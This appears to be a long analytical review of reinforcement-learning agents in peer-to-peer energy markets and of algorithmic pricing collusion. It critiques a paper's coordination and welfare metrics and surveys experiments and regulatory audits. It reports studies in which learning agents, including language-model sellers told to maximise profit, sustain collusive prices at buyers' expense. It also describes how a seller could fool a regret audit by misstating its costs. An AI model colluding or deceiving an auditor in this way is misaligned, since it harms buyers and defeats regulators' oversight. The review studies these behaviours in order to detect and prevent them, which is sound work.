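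The score can also be high when a line is overloaded. If agents at one end of the network sell 350 kWh to agents at the other end, purchases and sales match and the score is 1, even if the line between them can carry only 300 kWh.

The simulator calculates "social welfare" as price times quantity summed over all trades, which is turnover. For the earlier example of a 40 kWh trade at 15 cents per kWh, this gives $6.00, although the real benefit was $5.60, or $2.80 to each side. At 20 cents, the seller would gain $2.00 more and the buyer $2.00 less, so the real benefit would still be $5.60, but the formula would give $8.00.

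The local-trade ratio is the share of traded energy that agents exchange with each other:

local-trade ratio = energy traded between agents / (energy traded between agents + energy traded with the operator)

If agents trade 40 kWh with each other and 60 kWh with the operator, the ratio is 0.4. Suppose one battery owner also sells 50 kWh to another and buys it back the next hour. Local trade rises to 140 kWh out of 200, and the ratio to 0.7, but the extra trading only wastes some energy in the batteries. The agents have some incentive to do this because their reward is higher for local trades than for trades with the operator.

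### Independent learners were steadier but paid more

Salazar-Peña and colleagues report these figures for the best algorithm under each way of training the agents:

| Measure | Central policy (APPO) | Central critic in training (SAC) | Independent learning (APPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-trade ratio | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean price | 110.7 | 118.8 | 253.9 |
| "Social welfare" | 33,023 | 21,210 | 44,545 |
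| Grid balance, mean and standard deviation (kWh) | −4.5 ± 57.4 | +46.5 ± 93.5 | −58.0 ± 39.1 |

The coordination score was 0.9 under the central policy and 0.7 under independent learning. The independent learners' grid balance never rose above zero, which Salazar-Peña and colleagues interpret as a constant need to import energy. They describe a trade-off in which the central policy keeps the grid close to balance on average, while the independent learners leave it further from balance but steadier, so the operator can plan for what they need.

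An average near zero can hide large surpluses and shortages that cancel out. One way to count both the average and the fluctuations is to take the square root of the mean squared plus the standard deviation squared. This gives a typical distance from balance of about 58 kWh for the central policy, 70 kWh for independent learning and 104 kWh for the design with a central critic. By this measure, independent learning was about a fifth further from balance than the central policy and a third closer than the design with a central critic.

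The reported coordination score does not fit these balances. If the independent learners import 58 kWh in an average hour, their score should be 1 − 58 / 1,800 = 0.97. A score of 0.7 would require an average gap of 540 kWh. Either the score and the balances measure different things, or one of them is wrong.

The grid balance is each agent's generation minus its demand, plus what it bought and minus what it sold, summed over all agents. Local trades cancel out in this sum, but purchases from the operator raise it, so a community that imported everything it needed could have a balance of zero. As the formula is written, a negative balance would indicate demand that agents left unmet or covered from their batteries, not imports.

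#### Higher prices and idle batteries

Independent learning scored highest on the simulator's welfare measure, with a total 35% higher than under the central policy. But the average price was 2.3 times as high, which suggests that the agents traded roughly 40% less energy. Salazar-Peña and colleagues recognise that high prices caused the higher welfare total and do not treat it as a gain in efficiency. They label prices as dollars per kWh in some places and per MWh in others. Only dollars per MWh is realistic, and it would make the welfare totals a thousand times too large, but this does not affect the comparison.

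The independent learners also used less of their flexibility, meaning the spare generation, unmet demand and battery capacity they could have traded. They used 9.0% of it in local trades, compared with 23.3% under the central policy. They tended to keep their batteries charged and did much of their local trading at night, when prices were high.

Salazar-Peña and colleagues attribute the high prices to buyers who bid more because they cannot be sure of getting the energy they need, and higher bids do raise the price under the midpoint rule. But battery owners who had learned to hold back energy together would also leave their batteries full, trade less and sell at high prices. So would owners who had explored too little to discover that selling more was profitable, as Abada and Lambin found in their storage market. The agents' contribution to the grid could therefore come from cautious bidding,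 collusion against buyers or poor learning, and the market-wide figures would look much the same.

In their conclusion, the researchers go further and state that independent learners gave up short-term trading gains when the signals showed grid stress. That would be cooperation in the strict sense, but the researchers don't report the comparison that would be needed to establish it, between what an agent earned at those moments and what it could have earned by trading freely.

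### Where the headline figures come from

According to the article's abstract, independent learners achieved a coordination score of 91.7% relative to the central benchmark. But the learners scored 0.7 and the benchmark 0.9, a ratio of 78%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because it could raise the ratio to at most 88% (0.75 / 0.85).

The 91.7% figure appears to come from rewards. Salazar-Peña and colleagues describe the gap between independent learning and central control as 8.3%, and 100 − 8.3 is 91.7. The independent learners' average reward was 2,998 and the central policy's highest reward was 3,272.1, a ratio of 91.6%. This ratio compares an average with a maximum. Rewards also do not measure coordination, since they also include each agent's trading profit and other terms.

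The abstract also states that independent learning reduced the variance of the grid balance by 31% compared with "hybrid architectures", meaning designs with a central critic. Compared with the hybrid design, the standard deviation was 58% lower (39.1 against 93.5) and the variance was 83% lower. The closest match to 31% is the 32% reduction in standard deviation compared with the central policy, from 57.4 to 39.1. The abstract therefore seems to name the wrong comparison and to understate the advantage over the hybrid design.

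However, that advantage may not be due to independent learning. The hybrid agents used SAC and the independent learners used APPO, so the comparison changes the algorithm as well as the training. Hybrid agents trained with APPO earned nearly as much as those trained with SAC, and comparing their grid balance with that of the independent learners would have been fairer.

The standard deviations describe only how much the balance varied over time. All nine combinations used the same random seed, so the results do not show whether independent learners would hold back less energy or import less with a different seed.

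### What random traders achieve

Some of the order in a market comes from its rules. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this by replacing the human traders in a double auction with "zero-intelligence" programs, which made random offers and learned nothing. In one version, the programs could not buy for more than a unit was worth to them or sell for less than it cost. With that limit, they captured nearly all the available gains from trade, about as much as people did. An efficient market is therefore not evidence that its traders are clever, and for the same reason a balanced grid may not be evidence that its agents are cooperating.

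*MARLEM* describes zero-intelligence agents as an essential baseline. These agents choose random prices and quantities within the market's bounds and their equipment's physical limits. The published demonstration uses seven of these agents on a network with a capacity of 1,200 kW, first without batteries and then with them.

Without batteries, prices clustered around $140 and $230 per MWh, depending on whether solar energy was plentiful or scarce. With batteries, they formed a single cluster averaging $152. The imbalance became smoother, the coordination score rose, and the average reward increased from −61,556 to +42,930. None of the agents had learned anything, so the higher score cannot reflect better cooperation.

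Batteries may not be the whole explanation. According to the article, the second group's generation and demand were designed in advance to complement each other, so that agents with spare energy in the morning could supply those that needed it in the evening. The operator also went from main seller to main buyer. Storing energy always loses some of it, so over a full day batteries alone could cause that change only if they started with energy that the agents then sold. Otherwise, the agents' generation and demand must also have changed.

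Salazar-Peña and colleagues do not report results for random agents in their eight-agent market, which would help in interpreting the coordination scores, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose each agent is equally likely to buy or sell and orders a random quantity between 0 and 180 kWh, the most the market allows. Purchases and sales partly cancel out, leaving an average gap of about 235 kWh, so the average coordination score is 1 − 235 / 1,800, or 0.87. This estimate ignores the limits set by solar output and battery charge, which would change the result, but it suggests that a score of 0.7 or even 0.9 may be unremarkable on this grid.

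The collusion index avoids this problem because it has a benchmark at each end. A comparable index for energy markets could take as its zero the score of agents that learn from trading profit alone:

coordination gain = (observed score − score of profit-only agents) / (score under central control − score of profit-only agents)

Suppose central control scores 0.90 and independent learners score 0.70. The design would have delivered two thirds of the possible gain if profit-only agents scored 0.30, but only 9% if they scored 0.68. The article's conclusion mentions reduced reliance on the external grid "compared to non-cooperative baselines", but the article reports no results for any such baseline.

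### Telling a response from a shared routine

The correlation between signals and actions, which Salazar-Peña and colleagues call "responsiveness" and for which they report no value, cannot separate agents that respond to each other from agents that share a routine. Two batteries that charge from the sun show how complete the confusion can be:

| Hour | Sunshine (share of maximum) | Battery A charges (kWh) | Battery B charges (kWh) | Average congestion |
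|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 10% |
| 10:00 | 0.6 | 12 | 18 | 30% |
| 12:00 | 1.0 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| 14:00 | 0.8 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| 16:00 | 0.4 | 8 | 12 | 20% |

Battery A always charges 20 kWh times the amount of sunshine, and battery B charges 30 kWh times that amount. Their charging therefore has a correlation of exactly 1, and each battery's correlation with congestion is also 1. But B would still charge 30 kWh if a researcher disconnected A at noon, and neither battery would change its charging if the researcher changed the congestion figure to 5%.

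Agents in the eight-agent market could easily learn such a routine. The operator's prices follow the same daily pattern in every episode, and each agent has its own typical pattern of generation and demand.

#### Removing or shuffling the signal

Researchers could compare four versions of the market by training agents with the signals, with the reward terms for helping the grid, with both, and with neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average imbalance is 120 kWh with neither, 115 with the signals alone, 75 with the reward terms alone and 70 with both. Most of the improvement would then come from the reward terms, and the signals would contribute little. If the figures were instead 120, 115, 110 and 70, neither part would achieve much alone, which would be good support for the theory that agents need both information and an incentive.

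A version without shared signals would have to leave out the grid balance, net imports and the volume of local trade as well as the ten system-wide figures. These three are among the sixteen market figures an agent sees, and if only the ten were removed, it could still use them to learn about the rest of the market.

Testing agents that have already been trained is quicker, but setting a signal to zero can mislead. The agents may never have seen a zero in training, so they might behave badly because the input is unfamiliar, not because they need the information. Shuffling the signal between days avoids this problem. At 6 p.m., for example, the researcher could give the agents the 6 p.m. congestion figure from a different simulated day. The figure would still be realistic for that hour but would no longer depend on what the other agents had just done. If the grid stayed equally well balanced,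 the agents could not have been relying on the signal to respond to each other.

Shuffling the hours within a day would be a worse test because it would also remove the signal's information about the time of day. Agents that used congestion only to tell the time would then do worse and wrongly appear to be responding to their neighbours.

### One agent's influence on another

Shuffling tests whether agents use a signal. A related method measures how much one agent's action changes another's. Natasha Jaques and colleagues developed it in 2019 to train agents, by giving them extra reward for influencing each other, but researchers can also use it to study agents that are already trained. They take the probabilities of B's possible actions after what A actually did, and compare them with the average probabilities over everything A might have done instead. In symbols, if a is A's action and b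 is B's,

influence = sum over b of p(b | a) × log₂ [p(b | a) / p̄(b)]

where p(b | a) is the probability that B does b after A does a, and p̄(b) is the average.

Suppose A charges its battery half the time. B charges 20% of the time after A charges and 80% of the time after A waits, which averages to 50%. When A charges, its influence on B is 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.28 bits. If both batteries simply charge whenever the sun shines, A's action doesn't change B's probabilities, so the influence is zero even though their actions are perfectly correlated.

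In MARLEM, A's order affects the figures that B sees an hour later, so the comparison has to cover at least the following hour. A researcher could save the state of the market and run the next few hours twice with the same random numbers, once as normal and once with a forced change to A's order. This would adapt the impulse-response test to the energy market.

The result would still combine several kinds of influence. If A holds back energy, B may fail to fill its order, start the next hour with an emptier battery, and then buy more even if it ignores every shared signal. To isolate the effect of the signals, the researcher would have to change only the signals B sees and leave its battery and unmet demand as they were.

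Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, also distinguish between two ways an action can inform others. It can do so through its effect on the environment, as when a large purchase raises congestion, or through the fact that the agent chose it. The second way requires a shared code in which certain actions stand for particular messages, and their agents get this code from a central mapping. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, this raised the average score to 24.91 out of 25, from 23.81 for the best previous learning method.

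Energy agents could in principle develop their own code for signalling to each other. For example, they can all see each other's reputation scores, and an agent could signal by changing its own score through the prices it offers. A measure of influence would pick up both such a code and an ordinary response to congestion. Whether the code counts as implicit cooperation would depend on whether the agents had developed it themselves or received it from the designers, as Wang and colleagues' agents did.

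Influence can also be harmful. If A holds energy back and B responds by raising its price, the measure would be high, but the two would be helping each other at the buyers' expense. Researchers therefore also need to know who gains from the response.

### Whether agents have anything to resist

Agents cooperate in the strict sense only if they could gain by defecting instead. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a diagram for checking this. It shows what one person earns by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many others cooperate.

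Suppose that each of eight battery owners can either wait when the grid is congested or charge anyway. If c is the number of other owners who wait, an owner earns 5 + c by waiting and 7 + c by charging. The last column adds a bonus of 3 for waiting, such as a designer might include in the reward:

| Others who wait | Owner waits | Owner charges | Owner waits, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
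| 3 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 7 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

Without the bonus, an owner always earns 2 more by charging than by waiting, but each of the eight earns 12 if everyone waits and only 7 if everyone charges. This is a social dilemma, and owners who wait are cooperating. With the bonus, an owner always earns more by waiting, so owners who wait are just maximising their own rewards, even though the grid looks the same.

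A real energy agent follows a policy over many hours rather than making one choice between waiting and charging, so researchers first have to decide which policies count as cooperative. Okoń (2025) did this in *Uncovering Sequential Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by adapting a method that Joel Leibo and colleagues had introduced for simple video games. In the simulated community, households with solar panels share one battery that anyone can fill or empty, so a household can take energy that others have stored and give nothing back.

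Okoń trained one set of households with plentiful solar energy and another with a sixth as much. The households trained in plenty put more into the battery and took less out, so they served as the cooperators, and those trained in scarcity served as the defectors. Each set contained 30 policies from ten training runs. Okoń then drew policies from both sets and ran them together in the same market, to measure four payoffs:

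- R, when both cooperate
- P, when both defect
- T, for a defector whose partner cooperates
- S, for a cooperator whose partner defects

A dilemma requires that R > P and R > S. It also requires that 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation is better than taking turns exploiting each other. Finally, there must be a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

Some of the matches met these conditions through greed, some through fear and some through both. Dilemmas were more common when solar energy was scarce. Even in a market with little sun, two households trained with plentiful solar energy earned the most in total, followed by a mixed pair and then by two households trained with scarce solar energy. But within mixed pairs, the household trained with scarce solar energy did better than its partner, as would be expected if it was exploiting that partner.

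Differences in skill may explain part of this. In a separate experiment without a shared battery, households trained in scarcity had learned less well and sold surplus energy at low prices when storing it would have been better. Two such households might therefore do badly together because they use the shared battery poorly, not because they are selfish. Poor skill would not explain why they came out ahead in mixed pairs, so the evidence for a temptation to defect is reasonably good. The size of the loss from defection is less certain.

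Okoń also found that adding a reward for community-friendly use of the battery raised the households' combined reward by more than 23%. The training reward is based on energy costs, so the combined reward is closer to a measure of welfare than turnover is.

The result may not carry over to MARLEM, where every battery has an owner and agents pay for the energy they receive, so no agent can empty a neighbour's battery for free. Agents might still be tempted to overload a line or hold back energy, but Salazar-Peña and colleagues have not measured whether this would benefit them. They could calculate each agent's best-response gain, which is the most it could gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs, once in points and once in money. If an agent could gain no points but could earn more money by ignoring the grid, it would be responding to its designer's bonus. If it could not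 earn more money either, as is nearly true of the buildings that May and Musilek studied, the market's prices would already be enough to coordinate it.

### If a balanced grid is all that matters

An engineer could reply that the aim is a stable grid, and that it doesn't matter whether agents achieve it by responding to each other, following the sun or collecting a bonus. That is a fair answer for an operator that has to supply power reliably. It is also a reason to judge designs by physical results rather than by a coordination score that depends on the grid capacity someone entered. Charbonnier, for example, measured how often voltage strayed outside its limits and compared this with homes that did not coordinate.

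The reply is less convincing when conditions change. Batteries that follow a daily routine may balance the grid on every simulated day that resembles their training, but then all charge at the wrong time when a storm arrives or a large solar farm shuts down. Agents that respond to congestion have at least some chance of adapting.

It also does not cover Salazar-Peña and colleagues' advice that operators broadcast reliable system-wide figures because these are enough to make agents coordinate. That advice depends on the figures causing the coordination. If shuffling them made no difference, an operator could skip the broadcasts and give each battery a timetable.

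## Do the findings hold in larger and less transparent markets?

Most pricing experiments so far pair two identical sellers that use tabular Q-learning and see each other's last price. Real firms often have several competitors, use different software and see only part of what their rivals do. They may not use Q-learning either. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is an important or widespread method of setting prices.

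### Sellers that learn with neural networks

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared tabular Q-learning with PPO and with deep Q-networks (DQN). A DQN seller replaces the table with a neural network and learns from random samples of its stored experience. The researchers trained pairs of identical sellers 20 times in each of three markets, always with 15 possible prices. The approximate profit indices were:

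| Market | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pricing game | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All buyers choose the cheaper seller | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The same, with limited production capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the lower prices of DQN sellers to random sampling from stored experience. A tabular seller learns from each period as it happens, so a long run of similar periods can fix a high price in its table. Random sampling breaks up such runs. The explanation is plausible, but they do not report a test in which DQN sellers learned without random sampling. The soft actor-critic sellers Frick studied also learn from stored experience, and some learned to punish price cuts.

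Other results conflict more directly. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites work by Hettich in which DQN sellers reached collusive prices faster than tabular ones. Frick also tested PPO in the pricing game and got a profit index above 80% within about 5,000 periods, where Deng and colleagues got roughly zero, so knowing which algorithm a firm uses is evidently not enough to predict its prices. Frick's PPO sellers charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could have undercut them without retaliation. Deng and colleagues restricted PPO to 15 prices and Frick's main experiments use continuous ones, but neither study shows whether this difference explains the gap in profits.

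The average profit index of Frick's soft actor-critic sellers was about 30% across 100 runs. Sellers that picked prices at random would score about 40%, so this level is not a sign of collusion. The sellers' reactions to price cuts are better evidence. Of the one-period cuts that were unprofitable, 83% remained unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five periods. This partly answers the worry that a longer plan would be profitable despite the punishment, although repeating one price is a much weaker test than calculating the best possible plan.

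Frick also mapped where prices go from every starting point in one representative run. Prices returned to their usual high level after a small cut, but after a large one they settled near the Nash price and stayed there. In most of the tabular pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited, prices returned to the same place after any disturbance, so the return is little evidence of punishment. In Frick's run the outcome depended on the size of the cut, which is closer to what a punishment scheme would produce.

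### More sellers, and sellers that differ

Adding sellers weakens collusion among neural-network learners, as it does among tabular ones. Adding a third soft actor-critic seller lowered Frick's average profit index from about 30% to 25%, and the share of price cuts that were unprofitable from 36% to 30%. With four sellers, which is still a small market, profits were lower again, and punishments took about 100,000 periods to deter a sizeable share of cuts, twice as long as with two. Frick didn't have to change the exploration settings for three sellers, whereas Calvano and colleagues recovered part of the lost profit only by letting tabular sellers explore for longer.

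Differences between sellers can matter more than their number. Deng and colleagues gave two tabular sellers different learning rates and found that the faster learner generally charged less and earned more. They then trained a tabular seller against another tabular seller, fixed its strategy, and matched it with a new PPO or DQN seller. The tabular seller kept charging about 1.75 to 1.80, while the new seller learned to charge about 1.60. At prices of 1.80 and 1.60, the pricing game's demand formula gives the tabular seller a profit of 0.218, slightly below the Nash profit, and its rival 0.363, more than either would earn by sharing the monopoly profit.

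The tabular seller could not adapt, so this resembles Courthoud's test, in which a retrained seller exploited its frozen partner. It shows that the policy is exploitable, but the outcome might be different if both programs kept learning.

Deng and colleagues also mixed PPO and DQN, and concluded that a variety of algorithms tends to reduce supracompetitive pricing. In an unusual design, they trained the two algorithms in separate copies of the market and exchanged the updated policies every 1,000 periods. In the copy used to train PPO, PPO settled near the Nash price and earned almost a monopoly seller's profit, while DQN's price climbed towards the monopoly level. DQN's remaining customers still paid a high price, even though the pair was not colluding in a way that benefited DQN.

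Results are also mixed when firms have unequal costs. Calvano and colleagues report that collusion among their Q-learners persists when firms differ in cost or demand. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, where firms chose among pretrained programs, a cost difference largely ended collusion.

Sellers built on language models differ from all of these because they do not learn their policies in the market. They start with what they learned about business from their training text, follow a written instruction to maximise profit, and carry forward only recent market results and short notes to themselves. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed such sellers in a four-firm version of the pricing game, using each provider's cheapest model with reasoning at its minimum. In 200-period runs, four copies of Claude captured 79% of the available extra profit, four copies of Gemini captured 72%,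 and four copies of DeepSeek captured 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, and their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models made no significant difference on average, but the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than the average same-model market. High prices can therefore appear far sooner than with Q-learning, but they are weak evidence about independent learning because the models may already have encountered the idea of avoiding a price war.

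### Who chooses the learning settings?

Most experiments give both sellers identical learning settings. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that this assumption hides the real collusion. They reason that competing firms would each choose the settings that earned them the most, given the other's choice. If high prices arise only under settings that no firm would choose on its own, then someone must have coordinated the settings.

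The researchers tested this with a game between two designers. Each picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten possible values apiece, which gives 1,000 combinations per designer and a million pairs. The researchers ran every pair 40 times, for 40,000 periods each, in a market with seven prices where all buyers choose the cheaper seller. A designer's payoff is the average profit over the whole run, so profit lost to exploration lowers it.

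The designers' game has one equilibrium, in which both choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. These sellers pick prices at random more than a quarter of the time and give little weight to future profits. Their prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs of settings that earn the most are asymmetric, typically with one seller exploring heavily and the other learning to exploit it. These pairs are not equilibria, because at least one designer could do better by changing its settings.

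The argument usefully corrects experiments that leave out a firm's reasons for running the program. But the simulations include only constant exploration rates, so they do not directly test the fading exploration that Calvano and colleagues used. The results also depend on whether profits earned during learning are counted. When Carissimo and colleagues counted only the profits that the final policies would earn, the equilibrium discount factor rose to 0.99 and the exploration rate to 0.44. This is closer to the situation of a firm that trains its program in a simulator before using it.

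In Luo and colleagues' game, designers chose among pretrained programs, and there was an equilibrium with a profit index of about 70%. High prices can therefore survive competition between designers in at least one version of the game. Two firms might also buy the same software and keep its default settings. Their settings would then match without any agreement, and might not be best responses.

### When sellers cannot see what rivals did

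Hiding rivals' prices could prevent collusion, because a seller can only punish a price cut that it notices. This sometimes worked in experiments by Deng and colleagues. Tabular sellers that saw only their own last one or two prices ended near the Nash price, but prices were higher when they remembered three. Courthoud, Eschenbaum and colleagues, and Arslan and colleagues all found high prices among sellers that could not see their rival's. The effect of hiding prices seems to depend on the settings, which would make sense if some of those high prices come from coupled learning errors rather than retaliation.

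Firms can sometimes still retaliate when rivals' prices are hidden. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that choose how much to produce and see only the resulting market price. Demand varies at random, so a low price may mean that a rival produced too much or that buyers wanted less.

#### Price wars without cheating

*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a market with two sellers who have no costs. The market price is d minus their combined output, where d is either 290 or 310 with equal probability. On average, each seller earns 10,000 per period if both produce the Nash quantity of 100, and 11,250 if both reduce output to 75.

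If seller B produces 75 and sees a price of 140, it cannot tell whether demand was weak and A also produced 75 (290 − 150 = 140), or demand was strong and A produced 95 (310 − 170 = 140).

In Green and Porter's model, firms respond to the market price. They restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below that level, both firms produce the Nash quantity for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. Weak demand will sometimes start a price war even though neither firm has cheated, and each may know that neither has. They must still carry out the punishment, because a firm that expected no punishment after low prices would overproduce and attribute the low price to weak demand.

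How long must the war last? Let p be the chance that weak demand alone sets it off, p′ the chance if one firm overproduces, and T its length. Being in the cooperative phase is worth

v = 1,250 / [1 − δ + δp(1 − δ^T)]

more than competing forever, where 1,250 is the extra profit per period. Overproducing does not pay if the expected loss, δ(p′ − p)(1 − δ^T)v, is at least as large as the immediate gain. A seller that raises its output from 75 to 105 gains 1,350 on average. With δ = 0.95 and, for illustration, p = 0.1 and p′ = 0.6, a three-period war costs a cheat about 1,333, which is just too little. A four-period war costs about 1,629. The sellers would then spend 4 of every 14 periods fighting, on average, so collusion that works perfectly would still look unstable from outside.

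#### What Q-learners do with a noisy price

Calvano and colleagues trained Q-learners in this market. A seller whose state is only the last price cannot count how many periods a price war has lasted, so it cannot follow Green and Porter's rule exactly. The sellers instead learned to produce more the lower the last price was. After a sharp fall in price, they raised output a lot, then gradually lowered it to normal as the price recovered.

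A seller that produces more after its rival expands may not be punishing the rival, because the increase, like a price cut in the pricing game, may be profitable at once. If the rival expands to 105, a seller that stays at 75 earns 9,000 on average, and it would earn about 9,500 by raising its output to 97.5. The direction of the change is better evidence of punishment. A seller that maximised only current profit would choose 105, the highest output allowed, against a rival producing 75, but 97.5 against a rival producing 105. It would therefore produce less when its rival expanded, whereas these sellers produce more. This does not prove that the response would deter every profitable plan.

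The learning agents also raise output after weak demand. With only two demand levels, calculating firms could avoid this by setting the trigger price just below the lowest price that can occur when no firm cheats. The agents instead learn a cruder rule, raising output after any fall in price.

The profit index under four versions of the market was:

| What sellers see | Constant demand | Random demand |
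|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' last outputs | 84% | 80% |
| Only the last price | 90% | 76% |

With random demand, hiding outputs lowers the sellers' index by less than four percentage points. That comparison probably understates the effect of losing the information, because hiding outputs also shrinks each seller's table from 3,375 cells to 555, so the seller updates each cell more often. This would explain why sellers that see only the price do better than those that also see outputs when demand is constant and the price reveals total output exactly. Random demand lowers the index by about 4 points when outputs are visible and 13 when they are hidden.

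Hidden outputs therefore make collusion harder here, but not hard enough to restore competition. In the published version, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calvano and colleagues add the condition that the programs have enough time to finish learning.

### Electricity and financial markets

Studies that train independent learners to bid in electricity markets do not consistently find collusion, even though power companies bid against the same few rivals every day, which should favour it. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* reviews one study in which companies that each owned a single plant learned the Nash equilibrium when the network was not congested. In another, raising the discount factor during training raised the companies' profits above the equilibrium level. The retaliation account predicts this, since more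 patient companies have more to lose from a price war. But the discount factor also affects how the companies learn, as it did in the pricing game, so the profits alone do not identify the cause.

The model in *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design* shows why a competitive result can be hard to interpret. Its generating companies use independent PPO to choose investments in a simplified Italian electricity system. The researchers searched through many learning settings for ones that led to outcomes consistent with competition. This is reasonable for a model meant to compare market rules among competing firms, but the model can't show whether independent learners would compete, because the search favoured settings under which they did.

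Auction rules also affect whether learners collude. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes experiments by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which Q-learners bid repeatedly for an item. The learners reached the one-shot equilibrium when the winner paid the second-highest bid, but they kept bids low at the seller's expense when the winner paid its own bid. Changing the payment rule may therefore prevent some collusion without anyone having to inspect the bidders' software.

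In the financial market simulated by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, traders who know something about an asset's value profit most as a group if they trade cautiously, because large orders move the price towards the true value and use up their advantage. But each trader would like to trade more while the others hold back. The researchers identified two ways Q-learners come to trade cautiously, which closely match the two accounts of high prices.

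The first is a price trigger, as in Green and Porter's model. The traders hold back until the price moves far enough to suggest that one of them has traded aggressively, and then they all trade aggressively for a while. This requires a price that reveals enough about rivals' orders. It works only when random trading by others is limited and the market price does not follow the asset's value too closely.

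The other route needs no monitoring. Suppose a trader places a large order and random trading happens to move the price against it. The trader records a loss, lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If the price happens to move in its favour instead, it keeps placing large orders until later results correct its overestimate. Large orders are the most exposed to random price movements, so traders with the same learning method all drift towards small ones.

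This second route persists when random trading is heavy, so more random trading can end collusion that relies on threats without ending cautious trading. Wu and Zeevi's sellers, which ignored their rivals' prices, also kept prices high without threats. A regulator that made the market less transparent to disrupt retaliation might therefore see little change.

### Looking for collusion from outside

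Researchers who study real markets have to work with prices, sales and whatever they can learn about costs. They usually cannot freeze a firm's policy, force it to change its price or give it a new rival.

The best-known field study concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Deng and colleagues report that the study found an average rise in margins of 9%. According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third when two nearby competitors had both adopted the software, but did not change significantly when only one had.

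If the software only helped a station find a better price for its own customers, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the programs' effect on competition matters, but it doesn't show how they raised margins. The programs might retaliate, make correlated learning errors or follow rules that a common supplier designed. Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, so adopters may have differed from the rest in ways that are hard to measure.

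Ordinary Q-learning is probably too slow to explain the rise in margins. The rise took about two years, and Frick notes that prices changed about once an hour. That gives roughly 17,500 pricing periods, whereas tabular sellers need about a million and Frick's need 50,000. If the stations' programs learned to collude, they must have learned faster, trained in advance or begun with rules that already favoured high prices.

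*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* cites similar evidence from online pharmacies and e-commerce marketplaces. But Lee describes work by Brown and MacKay in which prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. A seller that can quickly undercut any price gives its slower rivals less reason to lower theirs. So higher prices after sellers adopt pricing software don't by themselves show that independent programs learned to collude.

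#### Patterns in prices

Carissimo and colleagues propose comparing two firms' prices with prices simulated under different settings. Noisy, similar and low prices are consistent with their equilibrium between designers, while smooth or steady prices count against it. A regulator could run this test without access to the firms' programs, but a shop that kept the same price all month would fail it. Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is not knowing which algorithms firms use.

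#### An audit based on regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that does not require the regulator to know how a pricing program works. It checks whether a seller could easily have earned more by charging other prices. The seller hands over its prices, the probability of choosing each one, its sales and its costs. If the program sometimes charges other prices at random, its sales in those periods show what it could have sold at those prices. The auditor gives more weight to rarely chosen prices to compensate for how seldom they appear.

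For each price the seller used, the auditor then calculates how much more the seller would have earned by always replacing that price with the best alternative. This measure, called swap regret, is stricter than comparing the seller's record with a single fixed price. Hartline explains in a later review that the stricter test matters because a rival can manipulate an algorithm that passes only the weaker one, and gain more than it could by committing to a strategy in advance. An algorithm with no swap regret does not allow that extra gain.

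Suppose two sellers in the pricing game both charge 1.78 and have a unit cost of 1. Each earns 0.323 per period, but could earn about 0.355 by charging 1.61 while its rival stayed at 1.78. Each seller's regret is the difference, about 0.032 per period, and a seller with that much regret fails the audit if the threshold is strict enough. It fails whether it keeps its price high to avoid retaliation or because it never learned that 1.61 was profitable. The audit therefore doesn't have to distinguish between these two explanations, which is the hardest problem in the simulations, but it treats a badly trained program like a collusive one.

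The audit's main weakness is that the seller may be able to mislead the auditor about its costs. If the seller can persuade the auditor that each unit costs 1.35, then 1.78 appears to be its best reply to a rival charging 1.78, and its measured regret falls to almost zero. An auditor who accepts any cost that would make the prices look competitive will pass a colluding seller. Independent evidence on costs limits how far the seller can lower its measured regret. If the auditor knows that the cost cannot exceed 1.10, for example, the seller can reduce it only to about 0.017. Whether the auditor then catches the seller depends on the threshold and on how much data the auditor has.

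#### What the law would have to decide

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that high prices harm buyers, whatever policies produce them. A regulator could act on that basis, but courts usually also need evidence of an agreement. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) observes that the algorithmic pricing cases brought in US courts so far fit this requirement. In one case, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

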